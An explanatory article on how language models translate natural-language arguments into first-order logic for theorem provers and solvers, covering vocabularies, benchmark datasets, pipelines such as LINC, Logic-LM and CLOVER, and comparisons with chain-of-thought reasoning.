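# Language-model translation of natural-language reasoning into first-order logic

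## What translating English into first-order logic involves

First-order logic is a formal language for describing things, their properties and the relations between them. It has a small grammar, and each formula can be read in only one way, so a computer program can work out what follows from a set of formulas. Philosophers use it to lay out arguments, and engineers use it to specify how a system must behave. People need training to translate English into it, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now attempt the translation. A second program can then check the reasoning, though the reliability of the result depends largely on the quality of the translation.

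Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues) traces the term to 2018 and to mathematics, where it meant turning informal statements and proofs into input for proof-checking software. Researchers have since applied the term to everyday reasoning as well. Before the term existed, Bos and Markert (2005) and others built rule-based translators, which parse a sentence and assemble a formula from its grammatical parts. These translators work when a sentence fits their rules, but free text often does not.

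### A short argument in formulas

Mensfelt and colleagues illustrate the task with this argument:

All squares have four sides. All four-sided things are shapes. Therefore all squares are shapes.

The translator first needs predicates, which are symbols for properties and relations. Three are enough here: Square(x) for "x is a square", FourSided(x) for "x has four sides" and Shape(x) for "x is a shape". The letter x is a variable, a placeholder for any thing whatever. In formulas the argument becomes:

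∀x (Square(x) → FourSided(x))

∀x (FourSided(x) → Shape(x))

Therefore: ∀x (Square(x) → Shape(x))

The sign ∀ is a quantifier and means "for all". The arrow is a connective and means "if … then". The top line means that for every thing x, if x is a square, then x has four sides. First-order logic has one other quantifier, ∃, which means "there exists". Its other connectives are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" (including both) and ↔ for "if and only if". It also has names for particular things. If a is the name of a figure on a blackboard, Square(a) means that this figure is a square. The formula ∃x (Shape(x) ∧ ¬Square(x)) means that at least one shape is not a square. A predicate can apply to more than one thing. For example, LeftOf(a, b) means "a is to the left of b".

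A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a conclusion from premises. Prover9, one of the best known, looks for a contradiction. It assumes that the premises are true and the conclusion is false, so some object c is a square but not a shape. Since c is a square, the top formula gives FourSided(c), and the next gives Shape(c). This contradicts the assumption that c is not a shape, so the conclusion follows from the premises.

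When the prover finds no proof of the conclusion, a researcher can have it try to prove the negation from the same premises. If the negation is provable, the premises contradict the conclusion. If neither is provable, the premises leave the conclusion open. The prover cannot always establish that neither proof exists, because the search never ends for some invalid arguments and no program can recognise all of them in advance. Users therefore set a time limit.

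### Validity and faithfulness

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. In logic, a situation is a non-empty collection of things, together with an assignment of which thing each name stands for and which things each predicate is true of. An argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion. The premises don't have to be true, so "All squares are edible, and all edible things are red, so all squares are red" is valid.

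Two formulas are logically equivalent when they entail each other. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, use the sentence "Tom likes every cat that is red", which comes out as:

∀x ((Cat(x) ∧ Red(x)) → Like(Tom, x))

The formula ∀x (¬(Cat(x) ∧ Red(x)) ∨ Like(Tom, x)) is equivalent to the original, so the two are true in exactly the same situations. It means that each thing either is not a red cat or is something Tom likes. Replacing only the arrow in the original formula with ∧ gives ∀x ((Cat(x) ∧ Red(x)) ∧ Like(Tom, x)), which means that everything is a red cat that Tom likes. The look of a formula is therefore a poor guide to its meaning, since this wrong formula differs from the original by one symbol while the equivalent formula differs in more places.

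Researchers often test equivalence with an SMT solver, usually Z3, which is a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together. To compare two formulas φ and ψ, they give Z3 the formula ¬(φ ↔ ψ), which is true exactly when φ and ψ differ in truth value. If Z3 shows that this formula can't be true, φ and ψ are equivalent. The test has the same theoretical limit as the prover. According to Carnap's *Translations*, a manual page for software that marks logic exercises, equivalence in first-order logic is undecidable, though a checker can catch most cases.

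With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a language model writes the proof in Lean's formal language, which is more expressive than first-order logic, and Lean checks every step. Much of the research on autoformalization in mathematics uses Lean or a similar system.

None of these tools examines the English. A translation is faithful when it means what the English means, no more and no less. Suppose a careless translator reads "squares" as "red squares" throughout the argument about shapes:

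∀x ((Square(x) ∧ Red(x)) → FourSided(x))

∀x (FourSided(x) → Shape(x))

Therefore: ∀x ((Square(x) ∧ Red(x)) → Shape(x))

Prover9 will prove this version as readily as the correct one, because this version is also valid, even though it differs from the argument in the text. The prover receives only the formulas, so it cannot check them against the English sentences.

Mensfelt and colleagues include this gap in their definition of the task. They distinguish a criterion of meaning, which defines when a sentence and a formula mean the same thing, from a validation criterion, which is a test that a computer can run but that only approximates the criterion of meaning. One such test compares a formula with a reference formula, which a dataset gives as the correct translation of the sentence. This test can be no more accurate than the reference.

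### Why a formula needs a vocabulary

Faithfulness also depends on something that the formula does not contain. Take the sentence "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B" and the formula

Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A, B)

The match looks obvious to anyone who reads English because the formula's symbols have English names. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of research on the task by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), argues that nothing in the formula settles what Cube means. It could stand for "x is a room". Renaming the symbols to get P₁(c₁) ∧ P₂(c₂) ∧ R(c₁, c₂) changes nothing logically, but it removes every hint of what they mean. A prover treats Cube as an arbitrary string of letters. Whether the formula is faithful is therefore undetermined until someone fixes the meanings of its symbols.

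The survey therefore ties each formula to a triple, ⟨σ, L, T⟩:

- The signature σ is the list of available symbols, with the number of places each predicate has. In the example it contains A, B, Cube (one place), Tet (one place) and LeftOf (two places).
- The labelling L gives each symbol its intended meaning in English, such as "x is a cube" for Cube.
- The background theory T is a set of formulas to take for granted, which may be empty. These are background axioms. ∀x (Cube(x) → ¬Tet(x)), which rules out anything that is both a cube and a tetrahedron, could be one.

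A signature and its labelling make up a vocabulary. Many papers use the term "ontology", some for the vocabulary and others for the whole triple of signature, labelling and background theory. The background theory matters most when the formulas are passed to a prover, because the prover has no information about cubes beyond what the axioms state.

Brunello and colleagues use this triple to define the task. The input is a text, plus optional background knowledge, which may include part or all of a vocabulary. The output is a formula together with its triple. The translation is correct if, under the meanings in L and the constraints in T, the formula holds exactly when the text is true. Most published systems take a sentence and return only a formula, so users have to guess the labelling from the names of the predicates.

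Even a correct translation need not be the only one. Apart from the fact that English sentences can be ambiguous, there is more than one way to divide a sentence into predicates. The survey's example is "Every student passed some exam". With a two-place predicate Passed(x, y) for "x passed y", it becomes:

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

A translator can instead fold the passing and the exam into a single predicate:

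∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))

Or the translator can bring in grades, with Grade(x, y, g) for "x got grade g in y":

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

All three translations can count as correct, but their vocabularies differ in what else they can express. With PassedSomeExam, one cannot say that Maria passed algebra and failed geometry, because the vocabulary has no terms for individual exams. Passed(x, y) can express this, but not her marks. The vocabulary with grades can express both, but its formulas are longer, and it assumes something the English sentence does not state, that passing an exam consists in getting a sufficient grade. Which is best depends on the rest of the text. If the next sentence is about one particular exam, PassedSomeExam is a bad choice.

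The choice also affects comparison. Z3 will not find these formulas equivalent, since it has no reason to connect the symbol PassedSomeExam with the symbol Passed. A background axiom can supply the connection:

∀x (PassedSomeExam(x) ↔ ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

With this axiom, the formula with PassedSomeExam and the formula with Passed entail each other. Without it, a solver may report "not equivalent" because one translation is wrong, or only because the two translators divided the sentence into predicates differently.

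### Choosing the vocabulary and translating into it

As a remedy, Brunello and colleagues proposed in a 2025 paper to split the task into two steps. The first is to choose the vocabulary by deciding which names and predicates a text needs and what each means. The second is to translate the text into a given vocabulary, so the model writes only the formula. In the example about Tom and the red cats, the model receives the sentence and a vocabulary with Tom, Jane, Like, Own, Cat, Dog and Red. It has to select the symbols it needs and combine them correctly.

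Their main reason is that the split makes checking possible. If the model's formula and the reference formula use the same symbols, Z3 can compare them directly. If the symbols differ, someone must first match the predicates, and the 2026 survey found no reliable method for that. The split also lets researchers see where a failure comes from. It suits much practical work too, because experts in a field can often settle on a vocabulary once and then have many sentences translated into it.

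There is some evidence that finding the right predicates is the main bottleneck for language models. Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025), in *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned models on sentence-formula pairs and found that they handled logical structure fairly robustly, and that supplying the predicates improved performance by 15–20%.

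A good score on translation into a given vocabulary therefore covers only what may be the easier half of the task. Whoever supplies the vocabulary has also made some of the translator's decisions. For example, by including PassedSomeExam, they have decided how finely to break down the sentence about the students. Someone who starts with a new text and no vocabulary has to do both halves, but Brunello and colleagues found no study that evaluates the quality of a vocabulary directly. Researchers infer it from whether the final formulas are correct.

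### Where the test sentences come from

Most evidence about language models as translators comes from a few datasets, which were built in very different ways. Correct reference formulas are hard to produce because only people trained in logic can write them.

Students and researchers with training in logic spent 980 hours on *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of 487 short "stories" (sets of premises) and 1,430 conclusions. Every sentence has a formula, and every conclusion has an entailment label of True (it follows from the premises), False (it contradicts them) or Unknown (they leave it open). For 304 of the stories, the writers made up premises about topics they found on random Wikipedia pages. For the other 183, they started with abstract templates that chained together syllogisms such as "All M are P; all S are M", then filled in real-life subjects.

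One story lists six types of wild turkey. It goes on to state that Tom is a wild turkey and belongs to none of the first five types. The label for "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True, and for "Joey is a wild turkey" it is Unknown. The formula for the opening premise has this shape:

∀x (WildTurkey(x) → (EasternWildTurkey(x) ∨ … ∨ OcellatedWildTurkey(x)))

Reviewers compared the English with the formulas and added common knowledge that the writers had left out, such as that if place A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. Finally, Schoelkopf and colleagues ran the formulas through an inference engine to confirm that they produced the labels. This check tests entailment and cannot establish that the formulas are faithful to the English. For example, the turkey formula omits that an Eastern wild turkey is a wild turkey, which the English surely implies, but the labels are still correct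 because no conclusion in the story depends on it.

FOLIO also shows how much of a translation is convention. Its annotators wrote "John is a bachelor" as Bachelor(John), without breaking "bachelor" down into "unmarried" and "man", and they ignored tense. To use the dataset for translation into a given vocabulary, Brunello and colleagues had to write a vocabulary by hand for each of the 339 stories in its training set.

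Yang and colleagues, who made MALLS in 2024, took a cheaper route. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write English sentences and translate them, which produced about 28,000 pairs. As Brunello and colleagues describe the procedure, a running count of word sequences kept the sentences varied. People checked 1,000 pairs, and the makers used the frequent mistakes among them to write rules for filtering the rest. The checked pairs became the test set. For every other pair the reference formula is itself a language model's translation, so a comparison with it measures agreement with GPT-4. (Later reviewers found errors in both MALLS and FOLIO, including the parts that people had written or checked.)

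The Grade Grinder corpus comes from an online program that marks exercises from the textbook *Language, Proof and Logic*. In *Student Translations of Natural Language into Logic*, Barker-Plummer, Cox and Dale (2011) released over 4.5 million translations of 275 English sentences that 55,000 students had submitted over ten years. More than 604,000 of the translations, about 13%, were wrong. The English sentences describe scenes in Tarski's World, a toy world of cubes, tetrahedra and dodecahedra of various sizes. Every exercise has the same vocabulary: a few names, and predicates such as Cube, Small, Larger, LeftOf and Between.

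*Evaluating LLMs Capabilities at Natural Language to Logic Translation*, by Brunello, Ferrarese and colleagues, studies an extract of student translations covering 208 sentences. For "b is smaller than a", one student correctly wrote Smaller(b, a) on the first attempt. Another wrote Larger(b, a), which is backwards, then corrected it to Larger(a, b), which the marking program also accepted. On the two hardest sentences, more than half of first attempts failed. Sentences had an average of 99 different accepted formulas each, and one had 1,150. Not all the accepted formulas for a sentence are strictly logically equivalent. Smaller(b, a) and Larger(a, b) are equivalent only given an axiom that links the two predicates, so the marking depends on a background theory even in a world of blocks.

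ProverQA works in the opposite direction, from formulas to English. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, first had a language model write a background story around a name and a keyword, such as Sawyer and "elegant". Their program then set a truth value for the final conclusion and worked backwards, adding rules that would support it and using Prover9 to compute the truth values of the facts involved. It also added irrelevant facts and rules as distractions. The language model then chose meanings for the predicates and wrote everything in English to suit the story. Where a general rule would have been absurd ("Everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both"), the model restricted it to Sawyer. The benchmark has 1,500 problems in three equal groups, which take one or two steps of reasoning, three to five, or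 six to nine. Because the formulas come first, the labels follow from them by construction, and any mismatch between a formula and its sentence is a mistake in the English.

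## The case for giving the inference to a theorem prover

Researchers who build translation pipelines argue that language models read English well but make mistakes in deduction, which a theorem prover does not. Because the prover cannot read English, they have the model translate the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, and the prover then checks whether the conclusion follows. The main alternative is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in English, step by step, before it answers.

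*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of how that kind of reasoning goes wrong. In one problem, international students in the United States have either an F1 or a J1 visa, and those with an F1 visa must apply for one of two work permits if they want to work. Mike is an international student who must apply for one of those permits if he wants to work. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, but he could have a J1 visa, because the premises don't rule out that J1 students have to apply too. In another answer, GPT-4 wrote that there was no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then marked the statement false instead of uncertain. It also sometimes failed to get from the premises to the conclusion when doing so took many steps.

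A prover makes none of these mistakes, but *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that the formulas must represent the problem correctly. Handing the inference to a prover therefore helps only if translating is easier for a model than reasoning, which Olausson and colleagues treated as an open question.

### From English to a verdict in LINC

LINC (Logical Inference via Neurosymbolic Computation) consists of little more than a language model, Prover9 and a vote, which makes it easy to follow:

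1. The prompt instructs the model to translate each premise and the conclusion into first-order logic, in a notation that software can pass to a prover. It includes up to eight solved examples from FOLIO, in which a formula follows each English sentence. "All paper is woodware", for instance, comes with a typed version of ∀x (Paper(x) → Woodware(x)).
2. The model writes formulas for the new problem. It receives no vocabulary, so it has to choose its names and predicates as it goes along.
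3. The software tries to read the formulas. A translation with a syntax error, such as a missing parenthesis, goes no further.
4. Prover9 tests whether the premises entail the conclusion or its negation. The verdict is True, False or Uncertain.
5. The model produces ten translations of the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ. The most frequent verdict becomes the answer, and in a tie the one that came up first wins.

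One of the solved examples asks whether a worksheet is not dispensable. Its premises include "All dispensable things are environment-friendly" and imply that a worksheet is environment-friendly. They don't imply that environment-friendly things are dispensable, or that they aren't. Prover9 finds no proof of the statement or its negation, so the verdict is Uncertain. A hasty reader might reverse the premise and answer False, which is the mistake GPT-4 made about Mike's visa.

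The vote matters a good deal for weaker models. In *LOGICPO*, Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya (2025) separately scored each translation that GPT-3.5 had produced for LINC. With eight solved examples in the prompt, 51% led to the right verdict, 25% to a wrong one and 24% to a syntax error. Olausson and colleagues had reported 62.6% correct verdicts with the vote. The comparison is rough because one paper lists 204 test problems and the other 182. Voting did not help chain-of-thought prompting on the same dataset.

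### Where the prover brought a gain

Olausson and colleagues tested LINC on FOLIO and on ProofWriter, a dataset of machine-generated facts and rules such as "All red people are young". They used 182 FOLIO problems, after dropping 22 with errors such as unbalanced parentheses in the reference formulas. The 360 ProofWriter problems have much simpler sentences but many more premises, about 19 each compared with five in FOLIO. The models, all now several generations old, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and StarCoder+, a much smaller open model.

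| Model | FOLIO, best result without a prover | FOLIO, LINC | ProofWriter, chain of thought | ProofWriter, LINC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder+ | 41.8% | 56.0% | near chance (33%) | about 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.9% | 62.6% | about 44% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 72.5% | about 72% | 98.3% |

(The "about" figures follow from the differences between methods that Olausson and colleagues report.)

GPT-4 gained nothing from the prover on FOLIO, where it scored slightly lower with LINC than with chain-of-thought prompting, though the difference was well within what chance would produce. On ProofWriter it gained 26 percentage points, probably because the sentences are short and easy to translate, while the problems can take up to five steps of deduction. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing without a prover once a proof needed more than one step, but was close to perfect at every depth with Prover9.

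In a control experiment, the models wrote formulas for the premises and then judged the conclusion themselves, without Prover9. This brought no clear benefit over answering directly. The gain therefore came from the prover's deductions rather than from writing formulas, and a model that could write usable formulas could not necessarily reason with them.

### How the translations failed

Olausson and colleagues sorted LINC's failures into three kinds. The first is the loss of information that the text leaves implicit. One FOLIO problem states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, that a person who gains knowledge becomes smarter, and that Harry read the book "Walden". It asks whether Harry is smarter than before, and the label is True. GPT-4 translated the rule about reading as:

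∀x ∀y ((Person(x) ∧ Reads(x, y) ∧ Book(y)) → Gains(x, Knowledge))

For Harry, it wrote only Reads(Harry, Walden). The rule applies to people, and no formula states that Harry is a person, so Prover9 returned Uncertain. People fill in such facts without noticing, and researchers have since tried several ways of adding them to the premises.

A translation can also lose information that the text states. The sentence about "Walden" calls it a book, but GPT-4 left out Book(Walden) as well. More often the cause is the choice of predicates. GPT-4 used the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician for a sentence about a Nazi German politician, so Prover9 could not derive that he was German. GPT-3.5 even failed on the argument about squares and shapes, because it wrote FourSides in one premise and FourSided in the other. Each formula is a reasonable translation of its own sentence, but a prover treats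 the two predicates as unrelated and cannot combine the premises.

Finally, 38% of StarCoder+'s translations, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 13% of GPT-4's contained syntax errors. The most common error was using one symbol in two roles. For example, GPT-4 used Summer both as a predicate, in Summer(x), and as the name of something that students love, in Loves(x, Summer).

The missing information pushed LINC's errors toward Uncertain. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, LINC answered Uncertain 57% of the time, compared with 41% for chain-of-thought prompting. When LINC answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain-of-thought. But it correctly identified only 60% of the conclusions labelled True or False, while chain-of-thought identified 75%. This pattern arises partly because removing a premise can never make a new conclusion provable, so a translation whose only error is missing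 premises can lose proofs but cannot create false ones.

The two methods also failed on mostly different problems. At least one was wrong on 74 problems, but both were wrong on only 21, and Olausson and colleagues judged 16 of those 21 to be ambiguous or faulty. Disagreement between the methods is therefore a useful warning sign, although the researchers did not build a system that combined them.

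### Writing formulas that a solver can use

*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pipeline. In earlier systems, the model wrote a Python program to compute the answer, so it still had to plan the calculation. In SatLM, the model writes a declarative specification, which is a list of what the problem states, and Z3 plans the calculation. For example, the model might write x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and ask for x − 2. It doesn't have to decide which equation to solve first, because Z3 finds that x is 2 and y is 1, which makes the answer 0.

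SatLM's largest gains came on school mathematics problems that require systems of equations. Its accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 43.4% for Python programs and 46.5% for chain-of-thought prompting, all using an OpenAI model of the time. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test (LSAT), SatLM reached only 35.0%, versus 23.5% for chain of thought.

SatLM can also decline to answer when the solver finds that the formulas contradict each other or allow several answers, because the translation is then probably wrong. A Python program usually gives no such warning unless it crashes.

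Logic-LM, the system of Pan and colleagues, uses a different solver for each type of problem and adds a repair step. When the solver reports an error, the model receives its own formulas, the error message and some examples of common mistakes with their corrections, then tries again, up to a fixed number of times. With GPT-3.5 and no repair, Pan and colleagues report that average accuracy over five datasets was about nine points higher than with chain-of-thought prompting (61% against 52%), a relative improvement of 18.4%. With GPT-4 the average gain was about five points, but on PrOntoQA, a set of machine-generated problems about invented creatures, Logic-LM scored 83.2% and chain of thought 98.8%.

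Repair let the solver run more formulas but hardly changed accuracy. On FOLIO, the share of GPT-4's translations that the solver could run rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy on those it could run went from 80.4% to 79.9%. This is because the solver returns an error message for broken syntax but not for a grammatical formula with the wrong meaning. In the story about wild turkeys, for example, GPT-4 wrote WildTurkey(eastern), which makes "eastern" the name of a turkey. The syntax is valid, but the formula does little to help the solver decide what kind of turkey Tom is.

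*NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) almost eliminated syntax errors by having an ordinary program, rather than the model, write the formulas. The model first classifies a sentence as a simple statement, a quantified statement or a compound of several statements. It identifies only the outermost part, such as "for all" or "or", and the system passes the remaining pieces back to the model as new sentences. The results form a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a formula fit together. The program then turns the tree into solver code, declaring names and predicates in one pass and writing the formulas in another.

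When Putra and colleagues put this translator into Logic-LM, the solver could run 99% of the output from all 13 open models they tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Before, the share had been as low as 1% for some models. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points on average, but the gain varied widely by dataset. Average accuracy rose from about 23% to 69% on ProofWriter, but only from about 18% to 37% on FOLIO, which is barely better than guessing among three answers. No model exceeded 41% on FOLIO. Small models can therefore produce nearly perfect syntax even when their translations of sentences written by people are close to useless.

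Some of the remaining errors come from the method itself. NL2Logic rewrote "John is unable to walk" as the negation of another sentence containing a negation, and repeated this endlessly. It sometimes read "Alice is not a student and does not like coffee" as the negation of a conjunction, which is weaker than two separate negations. On FOLIO, one of the larger models scored 40% with NL2Logic and 61% with a competing method that only constrains the model's output to a grammar. Breaking sentences down may help weaker models but hinder those that can handle whole sentences.

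### Getting the meaning right

Complex sentences remained a problem even when the syntax was correct. *Divide and Translate* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The Sales division is toured on two consecutive days, and on no other days." GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, translated the first half correctly: there is a day d such that Sales is toured on days d and d + 1. For "and on no other days" it wrote a formula that is always true and so doesn't rule out any other days. A correct translation must refer to the same two days and exclude Sales from all the others.

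CLOVER, a system by Ryu and colleagues, first has the model find the smallest complete statement in a sentence. It then adds the other parts one at a time, and the model translates each longer version given the earlier formulas. Since a sentence can be divided in several ways, this produces several candidate formulas. One of the two methods they tested for choosing among the candidates uses Z3 to group those that are logically equivalent, then picks a formula from the largest group.

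The other method looks for a situation in which two candidate formulas differ. For example, one candidate might correctly translate "Tom likes every cat that is red", while the other means that everything is a red cat that Tom likes. Z3 might produce a situation with a red cat that Tom likes and a black dog that he doesn't, which makes the first formula true and the second false. The system then asks the model whether the English sentence is true in that situation. If the model answers yes, the system rejects the second formula. This checks the formulas against the English sentence, which a prover alone cannot do, although the result still depends on the model's reading.

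On the LSAT puzzles, CLOVER with GPT-4o scored 62.8%, against 42.4% for Logic-LM and 36.8% for chain of thought. On FOLIO the margins were much smaller, with scores of 78.8%, 75.4% and 73.9%. Decomposition accounted for only part of the gain on the LSAT puzzles. Fixing the vocabulary first and then translating each sentence in one go gave 53.3%. Adding decomposition without a method for choosing among candidates raised this only to 55.0%, and adding the search for distinguishing situations brought it to 62.8%. These scores include some unaided reasoning, because both CLOVER and Logic-LM fall back on chain of thought when the solver cannot run the formulas. CLOVER did so on about 40% of the LSAT puzzles. When only answers from the solver are counted, CLOVER scored 46.8% and Logic-LM 17.3%.

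Vishwanadha and colleagues argue for translating a problem as a whole, so that the predicates match from one sentence to the next. When GPT-3.5 translated sentence by sentence, only 7% of its translations led to the right verdict and 84% contained syntax errors. When it translated whole problems, given the same number of solved examples, 52% led to the right verdict. CLOVER also translates sentence by sentence, but it first sets a common vocabulary, so the two results are compatible. Letting the model choose new predicates for each sentence seems to cause the poor results.

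They then trained open models on whole problems. They generated 30 translations of each FOLIO story, ran them through Prover9, and trained the models to prefer translations for which the prover's verdict matched the dataset's label. Their best model, based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, produced 6% more correct results than GPT-4 and 8% fewer syntax errors. However, matching the label is a weak test of whether a translation preserves the meaning. One translation that passed includes a formula under which everything is an SAT test.

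### Reasoning models without a solver

Most of these gains date from a time when models reasoned poorly on their own. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. The rival view is that these models no longer need a solver, because they can reason about the problem in English and avoid losing information by translating it into logic.

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) compared the two approaches in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They tested four models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Each model had one attempt per problem, either to reason to an answer or to write formulas for a solver, with no voting, repair or fallback on chain of thought. If the solver could not read the formulas, the system picked an answer at random.

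The models had almost no room to improve on the established datasets. In ProofWriter's hardest group, GPT-5 scored 98.60% alone and 98.66% with a solver. Gemini gained the most, from 96.43% to 98.66%. On PrOntoQA, every model scored 100% with and without the solver. On puzzles about the order of objects, all four models did worse with the solver, by between 0.3 and 1 percentage point. Three years earlier, LINC had raised GPT-4's ProofWriter score by 26 points.

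These problems require at most five steps or so, however. Wang and colleagues therefore used the method behind ProverQA to make problems with up to 17 steps:

| Steps of reasoning | Chain of thought | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

(The paper's headline figures of 76.7% and 62.2% are the shares of the initial accuracy that remain at 14–17 steps.)

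The two approaches are practically equal on problems of up to five steps, and after that the solver's lead grows to 14 points. Accuracy also fell less with the solver when Wang and colleagues added more and more irrelevant rules and facts to problems of six to nine steps. It dropped from 86.7% to 83.7% with the solver and from 83.0% to 77.0% without it.

The solver pipeline also lost accuracy on longer problems, although the solver reasons as well over 17 steps as over two. The extra errors come from translation, because a longer problem offers more chances to define a predicate twice or use it inconsistently. At 14–17 steps, the pipeline gave the right answer for 98% of the conclusions labelled Uncertain, but for only 58% of those labelled True and 56% of those labelled False. LINC had shown the same imbalance, and information lost in translation is again a plausible explanation. Chain of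 thought did worse on all three labels, with 94%, 43% and 29% respectively.

Two features of the test probably favoured the solver. The problems began as formulas, so a faithful formal translation was certain to exist, and Wang and colleagues treat the solver's advantage as an upper bound. The prompt also included explanations of some of the dataset's conventions, which a person with an ordinary text would not have. One instruction was to translate "If a writer expresses well, then they share ideas" as a rule about everyone, without a predicate for writers. This avoids the problem LINC had with Harry, because no premise has to establish that anyone is a writer.

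In some cases, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. With a solver, Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, improved by 2 to 10 points on all three established datasets, while Gemma3-27B improved on one and did worse on two. GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, fell from 98.8% to 45.0% on ProofWriter when it had to write formulas. Small versions of DeepSeek-R1 tried to solve the problems in English instead of translating them as instructed. So a model can be good at reasoning but bad at writing formulas, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the original division of labour.

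The rival view is largely right about accuracy on short arguments in clear English, but it was wrong about how the models of 2025 handled long chains. Newer models may well reason reliably over longer chains, in which case the solver would start to help only on chains longer still, but they could also translate better. None of these datasets contains the nested clauses and vague references of ordinary argumentative prose, and Wang and colleagues leave open which approach would handle them worse.

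### What a proof adds when accuracy is equal

The remaining argument for a prover is that it helps a reader check whether the reasoning supports the answer. Wang and colleagues reproduce Claude Sonnet 4's answer to a puzzle about ordering five vehicles by age. One clue was that the limousine is older than the sedan. The model wrote that the limousine is newer but still chose the correct option. Scoring only the answer counts this as a success, even though the written reasoning does not support it. In another case the model decided that Bob could not be white because he was green, reasoning that people in logic puzzles typically have one colour, although the premises allowed him to be both.

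A solver cannot slip in an assumption of this kind. As Ye and colleagues point out, the solvers they consider can output a proof along with the answer. For Harry and "Walden", with the two missing facts added, a proof by contradiction could run as follows:

1. ∀x ∀y ((Person(x) ∧ Reads(x, y) ∧ Book(y)) → Gains(x, Knowledge)) (premise)
2. ∀x (Gains(x, Knowledge) → Smarter(x)) (premise)
3. Reads(Harry, Walden) (premise)
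4. Book(Walden) (premise)
5. Person(Harry) (added assumption)
6. ¬Smarter(Harry) (denial of the conclusion)
7. ¬Gains(Harry, Knowledge) (from 2 and 6)
8. Gains(Harry, Knowledge) (from 1, 3, 4 and 5)
9. Contradiction (from 7 and 8)

Every line of the proof is either a starting formula or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a second program can confirm this without a language model. A reader who doubts the conclusion therefore only has to check the starting formulas. Each one either translates a sentence in the text, which the reader can compare it with, or is an assumption that the text does not contain, like line 5. In a chain of thought written in English, any sentence may bring in something new, so the reader has to check every step.

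This benefit is smaller when the verdict is Uncertain, because a failure to find a proof may mean either that the conclusion does not follow or that the translation has lost something. A solver can sometimes produce a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, which may help a reader tell the two apart. In the Harry example, he would read "Walden" but not be a person, which points to the missing premise.

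Checking a proof also takes someone who can read formulas, and the studies described here score answers without measuring whether such readers catch more mistakes. The proof also doesn't cover the translation from English to formulas. Putra and colleagues warn that if a bad translation makes the premises contradict each other, they entail every conclusion, so users should also have the solver test whether the premises can all be true together.

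## The case that models already translate single sentences well

Early estimates of how often GPT-4 translates correctly varied widely. The FOLIO paper reported an accuracy of about 52% without solved examples in the prompt and 62% with them, while the MALLS paper reported a score of around 80% on its own data. Brunello and colleagues at the University of Udine argue that current chat models already translate single sentences well, and that faults in the tests explain much of the disagreement between estimates and much of the apparent failure.

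Both tests can mislead. The FOLIO figure comes from translating a whole story and checking whether a prover then returns the right entailment label, so a model that mistranslates one premise out of six can fail as completely as one that mistranslates all six. The MALLS figure is a similarity score that ignores quantifiers, so a wrong formula can score highly. Both tests also score the choice of vocabulary together with the translation into it. In a later survey, the group adds that researchers still lack a unified formulation of the task, and Brunello and colleagues try to supply one.

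### Testing the translation step alone

To isolate the translation step, the group supplied the vocabulary and counted a formula as correct only if Z3 found it equivalent to the reference. They gave the models no solved examples in the prompt but asked them to reason before answering. Each model translated every sentence five times.

Of the sentences, 159 came from the Grade Grinder corpus and used a single vocabulary. The corpus's makers share it with researchers on request but have not posted it publicly, so models are unlikely to have seen it in training. The other 1,565 were premises from FOLIO's training stories. The group left out FOLIO premises whose formulas use an exclusive "or" (one or the other, but not both), because the Grade Grinder formulas never do.

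| Model | Grade Grinder | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 72% |

The top two are small OpenAI models, and the other two are open models from Alibaba. The group regards the scores as lower bounds because it did not look for a better prompt. *Quizzing the Translation* (Suo and Emami, 2026) cites the study for accuracy above 90%, but only o3-mini scored that high, and only on the Grade Grinder sentences.

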